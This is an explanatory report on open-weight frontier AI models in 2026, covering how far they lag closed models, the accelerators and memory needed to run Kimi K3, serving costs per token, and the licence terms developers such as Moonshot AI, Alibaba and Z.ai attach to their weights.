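# Open-weight frontier models and who controls the compute behind them

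## What open weights are and what compute they depend on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together they determine its behaviour. Most people have used AI models only through chatbots, with a company's computers running the model. With ChatGPT or Claude, the weights stay with the company and its partners. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others have instead published the weights of strong models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.

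Frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time, need a great deal of computing hardware to train and run, and most of that hardware is in one country. A developer can give away its model's weights and still depend on rented, foreign-owned hardware for training.

### Training, inference and the machines for both

Training starts from weights that are close to random. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the model general ability, and later rounds of training teach it to answer questions usefully. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. A single chip doing a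 million billion operations a second would need to run nonstop for about 155 years to do that many. Developers therefore use thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend).

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. A developer pays for a training run once per model generation, over weeks or months, whereas inference is an expense that recurs billions of times over the model's life (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). The two jobs can also call for different chips. Amazon's cloud business, for example, offers its Trainium line for training and its Inferentia line for inference. "Compute" usually means everything involved in either job, including the data centres and the power.

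Many developers own little of the computing hardware they use. A cloud provider rents out computing capacity in its data centres. A host runs a model on its own or rented hardware and sells access to it. The developer of a closed model decides who may host it. Once a model's weights are public, any company with the necessary hardware can host the model if the licence allows it, and a customer with its own hardware can run it without a host.

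### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

An outsider can send requests to a closed model and receive answers for as long as the developer permits. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, change the model or retire it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can obtain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can host the model privately without sending data back to its maker, adapt it to their own tasks, pay only for the compute, and build on a base that no provider can alter or withdraw. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service in mid-July 2026, it promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, outside developers could buy answers from K3 but could not inspect it, modify it or run it themselves, as Axios'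 *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out.

People who download a model's weights cannot reproduce the model from scratch without its training code and data, which many "open" releases leave out, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the weights, the data and the code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland has also released all three for a national model trained on public supercomputers. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

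Usage is looser in practice. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" if its licence is on the Open Source Initiative's approved list, whether or not the training data is public. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which carries the approved Apache 2.0 licence, is fully open by that test but only open-weight by Lambert's. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It counts a model as "fully open and sovereign" only if every step and ingredient used to produce its weights is public, though it accepts widely used public datasets as a starting point. A model that a company makes by further training someone else's open weights fails this test if the original data and training recipe are secret. That seems right if the question is dependence, because the company controls its copy but has to wait for the original developer to release a better base model, or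 pay to train one itself.

### Six links from developer to user

Between the developer of a model and the person who types a question lie six things that somebody can own, refuse or regulate:

1. Training compute: the accelerators and data centres on which the developer makes the model.
2. The weights: the file, and whoever holds a copy of it.
3. The licence: the terms on which others may use that file.
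4. Serving hardware: the accelerators that run the finished model for its users.
5. The operator's jurisdiction: the country or countries whose law binds the company running the service. A promise to keep data in Frankfurt does not remove an American operator from the reach of American law.
6. Chip supply: the companies that design and make accelerators, and the governments that decide where those may be sold.

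Suppose a well-funded developer in Lyon has no data centre. It trains its model on accelerators rented from an American cloud provider and sells a chatbot that runs on the same machines. As long as the model stays closed, every customer depends on that provider. If the provider ends the contract, or the US government orders it to, training stops and the chatbot goes offline.

Now the company publishes its weights under a permissive licence, which lets others use, change and resell the model. A hospital in Munich downloads the weights and runs the model on its own accelerators in its basement. The hospital is now the operator of that copy, under German and EU law. The copy would keep working even if the American provider cancelled Lyon's contract.

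A bank in Madrid has no such basement, so it buys access to the same model from an American host. It still relies on American hardware and an American operator. The bank can now change hosts without changing models, but this helps only if another suitable host exists.

Even after publishing its weights, the Lyon company still needs the rented cloud to train its next model and, until it moves its chatbot, to run that too. Publication has not changed the chip supply for anyone either. The Munich hospital's accelerators come from the same few makers as the cloud provider's, and the hospital will have to buy from them again when it wants more. The hospital probably also downloaded the model from a site owned by a chipmaker. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that Hugging Face, the main site for published models, hosts more than three million of them and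 that Nvidia bought it in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. The hospital's existing copy does not depend on that site, but getting the next version might.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to the November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. These shares are based on where chips are located, not who operates them, so the share that a European developer could rent from a European company must be even smaller.

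### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls the largest Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was then 71 days behind the best public closed models. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) calculated this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, along with the lags for the other major releases since May 2024.

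In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI was already selling a comparable model as a closed product. By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier, a longer lag than Llama 3.1's, so closeness to the frontier alone can't explain its impact. R1 also offered a recent kind of capability, from a Chinese developer, as weights that anyone could download and keep.

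OpenAI followed with gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept closed, two days later. GPT-5 is clearly more capable. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, while the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141.

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) records that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as promised. The lag was 95 days.

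By then open-weight models were no longer used mainly by hobbyists. Gillin reports that their share of traffic on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. This is only one gateway, and its customers have already chosen to shop around, but those limits are unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in eight months.

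Moonshot launched its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same two steps, opening a paid service on 23 October and releasing the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights release made the model available for independent deployment. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December.

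### How far behind the closed models they are

On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models and Ergo 177 days behind. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, finds the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high, and counts the days since.

| Model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Lag when weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
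|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in 29 days, although the model had not changed. This kind of lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes better weights, and then it drops. The leading closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than Kimi. The lag in days does not measure that difference in score.

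Epoch AI smooths out the jumps by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Since every ECI score is an estimate, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. If the open model beat an older closed one in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch counted it as having caught up. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index.

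That rule is generous, because an open model can score lower in 95 of 100 reruns and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag on the same data grew to six months. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Grogan's claim in March 2026 that open models had already reached frontier performance.

The size of the gap also depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale at its October launch. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead. On that scale alone, the gap appears to have nearly closed. Raschka preferred the Progress Index because the tests behind the firm's main index change from version to version, which makes comparisons over time unreliable.

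The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate counts back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, and counting from its release would give a lag of about four or five months.

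AISI does measure the lag from release to release, and in July it found a lag of four to seven months, depending on the kind of test. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan, and it treats the long tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. AISI's newer *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the November weights matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The same Kimi release was therefore about two months behind on Raschka's general index and about five months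 behind in cybersecurity.

The gap between open and closed models also varies across other tasks. Mozilla found open models level or ahead in writing the visible parts of websites and clearly behind in expert-graded professional work, though it notes that vendors ran most of these tests themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual and spatial reasoning, using photographs of furniture assembly, in which open models trailed by about seven months.

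Part of the unevenness may come from the tests rather than the models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch suggests, plausibly, that makers of open-weight models tune them harder for the public tests. If so, an index built mainly on public tests will overstate their performance, and three months is probably too low an estimate of the lag for work that resembles no published benchmark.

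All of these comparisons use closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka and Epoch both point out that the leading laboratories may have stronger models they have not released. That makes no difference to a customer choosing between available products, but the gap between the laboratories themselves could be longer than any of these figures.

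## The hardware needed to run a frontier open-weight model

Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it well takes at least eight of the newest accelerators. Renting eight at $4 an hour each would cost about $280,000 a year. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, and renting 64 would cost about $2.2 million a year. The minimum is eight mostly because an accelerator works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, and K3 has too many weights to fit in the memory of a handful of accelerators.

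### Memory for the weights

Two numbers determine how much memory a model's weights take up:

> memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Models commonly use 16 bits for each parameter. At that precision, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 TB. Moonshot AI instead stores most of them in four bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the format divides the parameters into groups of 32 and multiplies each group by its own eight-bit scale. The scale adds a quarter of a bit per parameter, and at 4.25 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.49 TB. Moonshot AI also applied this rounding during fine-tuning so that the model would learn to work with the less precise values.

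The download is slightly bigger because Moonshot AI left parts of the model out of the four-bit format, including the attention layers, which relate each word to the words before it. Willison gives the download size as 1.56 TB, and the cloud provider Hyperstack measured 1,560.94 GB.

Dividing 1.56 TB by the memory of one accelerator gives the minimum number of accelerators needed to hold the weights. The setups companies have published use more.

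| Accelerator | Memory each | Fewest that hold the weights | Number in published setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 or 32 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

Part of the excess arises because these accelerators usually come in servers of eight. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB of memory, about 120 GB too little, so the operator needs a whole second server. The rest is memory the model uses while running. K3 can "barely fit" in one B300 server, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a launch guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. AMD (2026) tested K3 on a single server of its own MI355X accelerators. Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's model card lists one compatible Dell server, a B300 machine.

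Older accelerators can run Moonshot AI's K3, but how well is less clear. vLLM's recipe uses two H200 servers, while Nvidia's guide uses 32 H200s for one copy of the model. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s with the full million-token context, although vLLM's launch guide does not list H100s as supported. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and the context is everything the model can take into account at once.) Hyperstack rents out H100s, so it has an interest in showing that they work, and one successful run is little evidence of how they would perform in a busy service. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, "struggles to serve K3 at all".

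The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about as much memory as K3 at the same precision, since its parameter count is unchanged. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese news site IT Home, 问舟 (2026) pointed out that being able to download a model this large is far from being able to run it locally, and all but ruled out running it on a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

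### Why using fewer parameters doesn't save memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its 93 layers, most of the weights are in 896 separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and only the 16 with the highest scores process it, along with two shared experts that process every token. In total, 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. Each active parameter takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token needs roughly 208 billion operations, about 96% fewer than the 5.6 trillion it would need if every parameter were active.

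Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory the model needs. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, and the operator can't know in advance which ones it will select, so all 896 experts in each layer have to stay in memory.

The published dimensions imply that the experts take up most of the memory. Each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. The experts in all 92 layers total 2.72 trillion parameters, but the 16 per layer used for a given token total only 49 billion. The other 55 billion active parameters are used for every token. If the experts are stored at 4.25 bits per parameter and everything else at 16, the experts need 1,446 GB and the rest needs 111 GB. The total of 1,557 GB is within 4 GB of what Hyperstack measured.

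Keeping K3's experts on an ordinary disk and loading only the chosen ones would be slow. Each token requires about 26 GB of experts, so a disk that reads 10 GB a second would need 2.6 seconds per token. K3 also generates long reasoning before it answers. A response of 5,000 tokens, reasoning included, would take about three and a half hours.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

A server also needs memory for every conversation in progress. It keeps a record of the text so far so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. In most models this record grows with every token. K3 limits the growth by keeping a fixed-size summary in 69 of its layers and a growing record in only the other 24.

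Even so, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, found that a B300 server with the weights loaded has room for only 3.25 million tokens of conversation, or about three conversations at K3's maximum length. They replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task by itself over many turns, with a median input of 142,000 tokens per turn. The server's total output rose as they added sessions, up to eight at a time. Beyond that, the sessions pushed one another's records out of memory, and the server had to reread long conversations from the start. It reused less than 10% of its earlier work, when it should have been able to reuse 95%.

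Sharing one copy of the weights among more accelerators leaves more memory free. Eight B300 servers, with 64 accelerators in total, have about 5.9 TB free if each server holds its own 1.56 TB copy, and up to 16.9 TB if they all share one. The real gain is smaller because operators usually duplicate some parts of the model for speed.

Splitting one copy of the model across accelerators depends on fast links between them, because each token's data has to travel to the accelerators that hold its chosen experts and back in each of the 92 layers. Links between servers are usually much slower than links within one. Moonshot therefore recommends "supernodes", in which 64 or more accelerators share fast links. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, connects 72 in one rack.

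The extra hardware would barely speed up the model for a single user. In vLLM's tests on GB300 accelerators, one user got 111 tokens a second with eight accelerators and 118 with 16. The extra accelerators help when the model serves many people at once. To produce one token for one user, the accelerators read about 137 GB of weights, made up of 111 GB that every token uses and 26 GB of experts chosen for that token. If 100 users each need a token at the same moment, the accelerators can read the 111 GB once for all of them.

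The experts need even larger batches. K3 uses only one in every 56 experts for each token, so a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert in a layer one token on average. For each expert to process about 100 tokens every time its weights are read, the host needs about 5,600 tokens in the same step, and each user ordinarily contributes one. K3's design reduces the computation per token, but only an operator with thousands of simultaneous users gets the lowest cost from it.

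### Cost per million tokens

Hosts quote prices per million tokens, and the hardware cost of running a model oneself converts to the same unit:

> cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

In July 2026 Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or $2 each. Newer accelerators cost more to rent, so $4 is a reasonable assumption for a B300 or GB300. Combining it with vLLM's launch measurements gives these costs:

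| How busy the hardware is | Tokens per hour | Hardware cost per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight accelerators, one user | 0.4 million | $32 | $80 |
| Eight accelerators, one user, with a draft model | 1.2 million | $32 | $27 |
| One accelerator's share of a busy system | 7.2 million | $4 | $0.56 |

The small draft model predicts several tokens ahead. K3 then checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than generating them one by one.

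Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens and $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if the input is still in its servers' memory from an earlier turn. When the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most at Moonshot's prices. Someone who rents eight accelerators for personal use therefore pays about five times the hosts' output price without the draft model, and nearly twice the hosts' price with it.

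The busy system looks far cheaper than a host, but vLLM does not specify whether its figure of more than 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator includes input. Even if it does, with eight input tokens for each output token, a host's price of $4.33 per million tokens ($39 for nine million) would still be nearly eight times the hardware cost per million.

Coding agents allow a closer comparison because there are figures for both cost and price on similar work. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, from one of the hosts, cites a test in which K3 on B300s handled 6,083 tokens a second per accelerator at about $0.10 per million tokens. Nearly all of those tokens must have been input, much of it reused. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, which covers the same benchmark, uses the costs of a very large cloud company that owns its hardware. At the same speed, renting each accelerator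 for $4 an hour would cost $0.18 per million tokens.

The median turn in the sessions that Chen and colleagues replayed had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Moonshot reports that its service reuses more than 90% of input in coding work. At exactly 90%, Moonshot would charge 3.8 cents for the reused input, 4.3 cents for the new input and less than a cent for the output. The total is about 8.8 cents, or $0.62 per million tokens. A full rented server does the same work for less than a third of that price.

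But renting saves money only if the server stays busy. At $32 an hour, it costs as much as buying 365 of those turns from a host, which is about 30% of what the server could handle in that time. A company that rents it around the clock but uses it only during a 40-hour working week would spend more than it would with a host, even at full load, because those hours are only 24% of the week. If its agents also ran overnight, it could save money. These estimates use medians and an assumed rent. They also leave out the cost of engineers and spare machines, so the true break-even point is probably higher.

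Renting 64 accelerators costs $2.2 million a year. The same money would buy about 70,000 such turns a day from a host, and few organisations need that many.

### Smaller models that fit on one server

Many tasks don't need K3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active per token. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 199 GB. That fits on three 80 GB accelerators, or on a single B300 with 89 GB to spare. Renting one B300 for a year at $4 an hour costs about $35,000. At 16 bits, the model would need 750 GB, which still fits comfortably on one B300 server.

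Its developers rank it first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agent work. It beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a simulated banking task. It did worse on expert-level science, which the developers call its main remaining gap.

That ranking does not seem to include Kimi K3. The paper puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 far ahead of every other open-weight model on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, but Moonshot's own results have K3 at 23.4 and GLM-5.2 at 20.9. The smaller model may be among the best that one server can run easily, but its ranking does not show that it matches K3.

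### Who can run their own copy

Individuals and most small companies can't realistically run K3 at a useful speed, but they can run a smaller model or buy access from a host. Hetzner, a German company, announced such a service in *Open Weight AI Models* on 1 December 2026. It runs the models in its European data centres and charges by use, so customers need no accelerators of their own. The "efficient" models it chose for the launch include GLM 5.3 but neither version of Kimi.

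A bank, a large hospital or a government department could afford one server, and a national government could easily afford 64 accelerators. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that control over inference is within reach of states that could never train frontier models at the leaders' pace. K3's costs support their claim about inference. A hospital with a handful of users, though, would be paying extra for privacy and control, because running K3 in-house would probably never be cheaper than using a host.

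Hosting a model for others is harder than running a private copy. Umans, a small host, served K3 from the model's first day without a partnership with Moonshot. An early setup gave fast answers but could handle only two sessions on each pair of machines, which Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* calls "a lab result, not a product". The company then tried putting prompt reading and answer writing on separate hardware, since the two jobs compete when they share it. Reading a prompt is limited by how fast the chips calculate, and writing the answer by how fast they read memory. One arrangement that vLLM tested uses eight accelerators for reading prompts and 16 for writing answers, so an operator needs 24 to run it.

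A GB300 rack makes financial sense for a host with thousands of users, but not for an operator with few. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares the rack with AMD's MI355X on the older Kimi K2 models, at equal speeds per user. At the fastest of three speeds, the rack handled about 76 requests at once and cost $0.354 per million tokens, while the AMD hardware cost $0.253 with only about eight requests. At the slowest speed, the rack handled about 2,151 requests and its cost fell to $0.049, compared with $0.130 for AMD.

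Customers had not seen much of that saving by the end of July. Chen and colleagues found no host on OpenRouter charging less than $3 for input and $15 for output on 30 July, three days after the weights came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) contrasts this with DeepSeek's R1, which undercut its closed rivals. Hosts had not had enough time for a price war over K3, and Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with the company before they sell the model.

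## Why well-funded developers release weights and what their licences keep back

A host that downloads Kimi K3 pays for accelerators, power and staff, but Moonshot AI also has to recover the cost of training the model. At $4 an hour per accelerator, the median coding-agent turn that Chen and colleagues measured costs about 2.6 cents to run on a full server. To recover $100 million of training costs over five billion such turns, a developer would have to add two cents to each and charge at least 4.6 cents. A rival host could charge 3.5 cents and still make a profit.

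When any host can sell the same model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of serving it, which leaves little to cover the fixed cost of training. Developers of closed models avoid this by deciding who may host them. The technology newsletter Interconnected points out that Chinese developers have earned money only from their own paid services, while other companies have collected some of the revenue from the same models.

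Moonshot keeps a short head start, since it was the only seller of K3 for 11 days and of K3.1 Pro for 12. Developers are unlikely to recover the cost of a frontier model in under two weeks, so they need another reason to publish their best weights.

### What developers gain from giving weights away

Some developers sell chips or data-centre capacity, and demand for both rises when free models lead more people to run them. In August 2026 the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Nvidia earns nothing from the weights, but it sells GB300 racks and promoted them for serving the model, noting that a model of that size "requires data-center-scale accelerated compute". Nvidia also publishes its own open models, the Nemotron series.

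Amazon probably gains in a similar way from Ergo, since a customer who runs an open-weight model on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon for the machines. Owning a strong open model also helps Amazon negotiate with other developers, because Amazon can offer its customers an alternative.

Moonshot has no chips or cloud to sell. Its first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected the response was so poor that the company published the weights of later generations. American programmers gradually adopted those models, and K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot was also short of compute. After launching K3, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers and reserved its capacity for existing ones, as the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported in Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Other hosts could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, as well as those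 who would never send their data to a Chinese company. Moonshot therefore gave up less revenue than the hosts earned from K3.

The French developer Mistral publishes many of its models under permissive licences and sells private deployment, customisation and support to companies and governments. Large models are hard to run well, so customers pay for help even when the weights are free. But other firms can sell help with the same models. Mistral has also kept some models closed, including Mistral Medium 3 in 2025.

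When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it argued that wide access to capable open models made in the United States would help spread AI built on democratic values. The release put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk because the company kept its stronger model, GPT-5, closed.

Meta's policy on releasing weights has changed. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta did not sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open, and in April 2026 the company launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, so Llama users who were counting on a stronger successor had to look elsewhere.

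Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a round led by Nvidia. It planned to publish its models' weights while keeping its datasets and training pipeline private, and to earn money from large companies and from governments that want to control their own AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who leads Reflection's work on AI governance, urges countries to create their own open-weight models. He appears sincere, but Reflection also hopes to sell to countries that want such models.

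### The Kimi K3 License, clause by clause

The licence that Moonshot AI attached to K3 starts with a broad permission. Anyone may use, copy, change, host and sell the model free of charge, subject to five clauses:

1. Every copy must carry the copyright notice and the permission text, and users must obey applicable law.
2. A company with a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.
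3. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
4. Clauses 2 and 3 do not apply to internal use. They also do not apply to people who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or a host that Moonshot has certified.
5. Moonshot offers no warranty and accepts no liability for the model or its output.

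"Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. It includes selling direct access to K3, but not building K3 into a particular feature of a finished product or passing customers' requests on to another host.

The $20 million in clause 2 refers to the group's total revenue, however little of it comes from K3. The clause also covers uses other than hosting, so a large company that sells access to other developers' models needs Moonshot's agreement even to use K3 inside an unrelated product.

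This is a recent change. Willison recorded that Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, had the same rule about displaying the name but did not require hosts to sign anything. Moonshot also stopped calling the licence a modified version of MIT, the short and very permissive licence it had used as the basis for K2's.

### A bank, a small host and a large cloud provider

A bank with billions in revenue owes Moonshot nothing if it runs K3 on its own server so that employees can search internal documents, because that is internal use. If the bank then puts K3 into the chatbot in its customer app, the use is no longer internal, because customers see the output. The bank still needs no agreement, since it is selling banking rather than access to a model.

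A large bank that uses K3 in its app might have to display K3's name. The bank could easily earn more than $20 million a month from customers who use the app, but the licence does not define which revenue counts as the app's.

The bank would have a bigger problem if another company in its group sold access to AI models. The group would then be over the threshold in clause 2, and the bank would need an agreement to use K3 unless the use was internal or went through a certified host. The definition of internal use is so narrow that, read literally, it excludes a report K3 helped to write once an employee sends it to a client.

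A host can sell K3 without asking or paying Moonshot until its revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. It then has to sign an agreement with Moonshot. If a large company buys the host, the buyer's revenue counts as well, so the acquisition alone could trigger the requirement. Any host that grows into a substantial business will reach $20 million fairly soon. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and concludes that in effect every host will need a deal with Moonshot, though that is too strong for the smallest hosts.

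Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all far above the threshold. Moonshot wants up to 30% of what they earn from K3 services, according to the Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The 30% is Moonshot's negotiating position, not a licence term, and the talks were still at an early stage in late August.

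On a coding-agent turn that sells for 8.8 cents, a 30% revenue share would be about 2.6 cents, as much as the host pays for the hardware. To cover both the hardware and the revenue share, the host would need to charge at least 3.8 cents a turn, of which Moonshot would get 1.1 cents. Hosts that share revenue therefore have less room to cut prices.

Tencent's technology news service described the remaining disagreements in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Moonshot and the cloud providers had not settled which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot would receive or how anyone would audit the number of tokens sold. A small host that sells K3 by the token can work out its K3 revenue easily. A large cloud provider may sell K3 as one item in a discounted contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and the two sides would have to agree on how much of that contract to attribute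 to K3. Some smaller cloud companies have already signed similar agreements. (Tencent is an investor in Moonshot and also publishes competing models.)

A cloud provider can probably earn money from K3 without any agreement with Moonshot. If a customer rents accelerators and installs K3 itself, the customer is using the model and the provider is only renting out machines, so Clause 2 does not seem to cover the rent. Moonshot's share would come from customers who want a ready-made service, and those with capable engineers can do without one.

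Customers who choose the ready-made service may get fewer rights than the public licence gives them. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, offers Kimi models on its platform, but its terms forbid customers to use the models or their output to build models that compete with Kimi. This includes distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The public K3 licence contains no such ban. A signed agreement also gives US authorities more to regulate than a free download does.

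### Permissive licences and versions kept back

Under the MIT licence, a host can build a business of any size on a model without paying its developer. The main condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 is almost as permissive. It adds an explicit patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent, and it requires people to mark the files they change.

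Meta's Llama licences already restricted use by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected only a handful of very large rivals. The newer thresholds apply to much smaller companies, and several are specifically for hosts.

| Model | Licence | Who needs further permission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MIT | Nobody |
| Tencent Hy4 preview | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
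| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Hosts with group revenue above $10 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Custom | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants with group revenue above $50 million |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Hosts with group revenue above $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Custom | All hosts and makers of AI work assistants |

Hosts above a certain size must pass a security review before any commercial use of GLM-5.3, and Z.ai decides what the review covers, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. This threshold probably has little to do with money. Z.ai had also held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with outside partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence. The review gives Z.ai a say over the largest clouds, but smaller hosts can serve the same GLM-5.3 weights without being reviewed.

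Alibaba's terms look more commercial. Its licences define "AI work assistants" as products mainly for coding or office work, such as its own QwenWork, so the terms cover some of Alibaba's direct competitors as well as hosts. The strictest terms apply to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is not its largest model. Hosts and makers of work assistants need a separate licence from Qwen before any commercial use of it, whatever their revenue, unless the use is purely internal. Forkast reports that Alibaba plans to ask large commercial users of its open weights for a share of revenue, although it had not settled on a rate.

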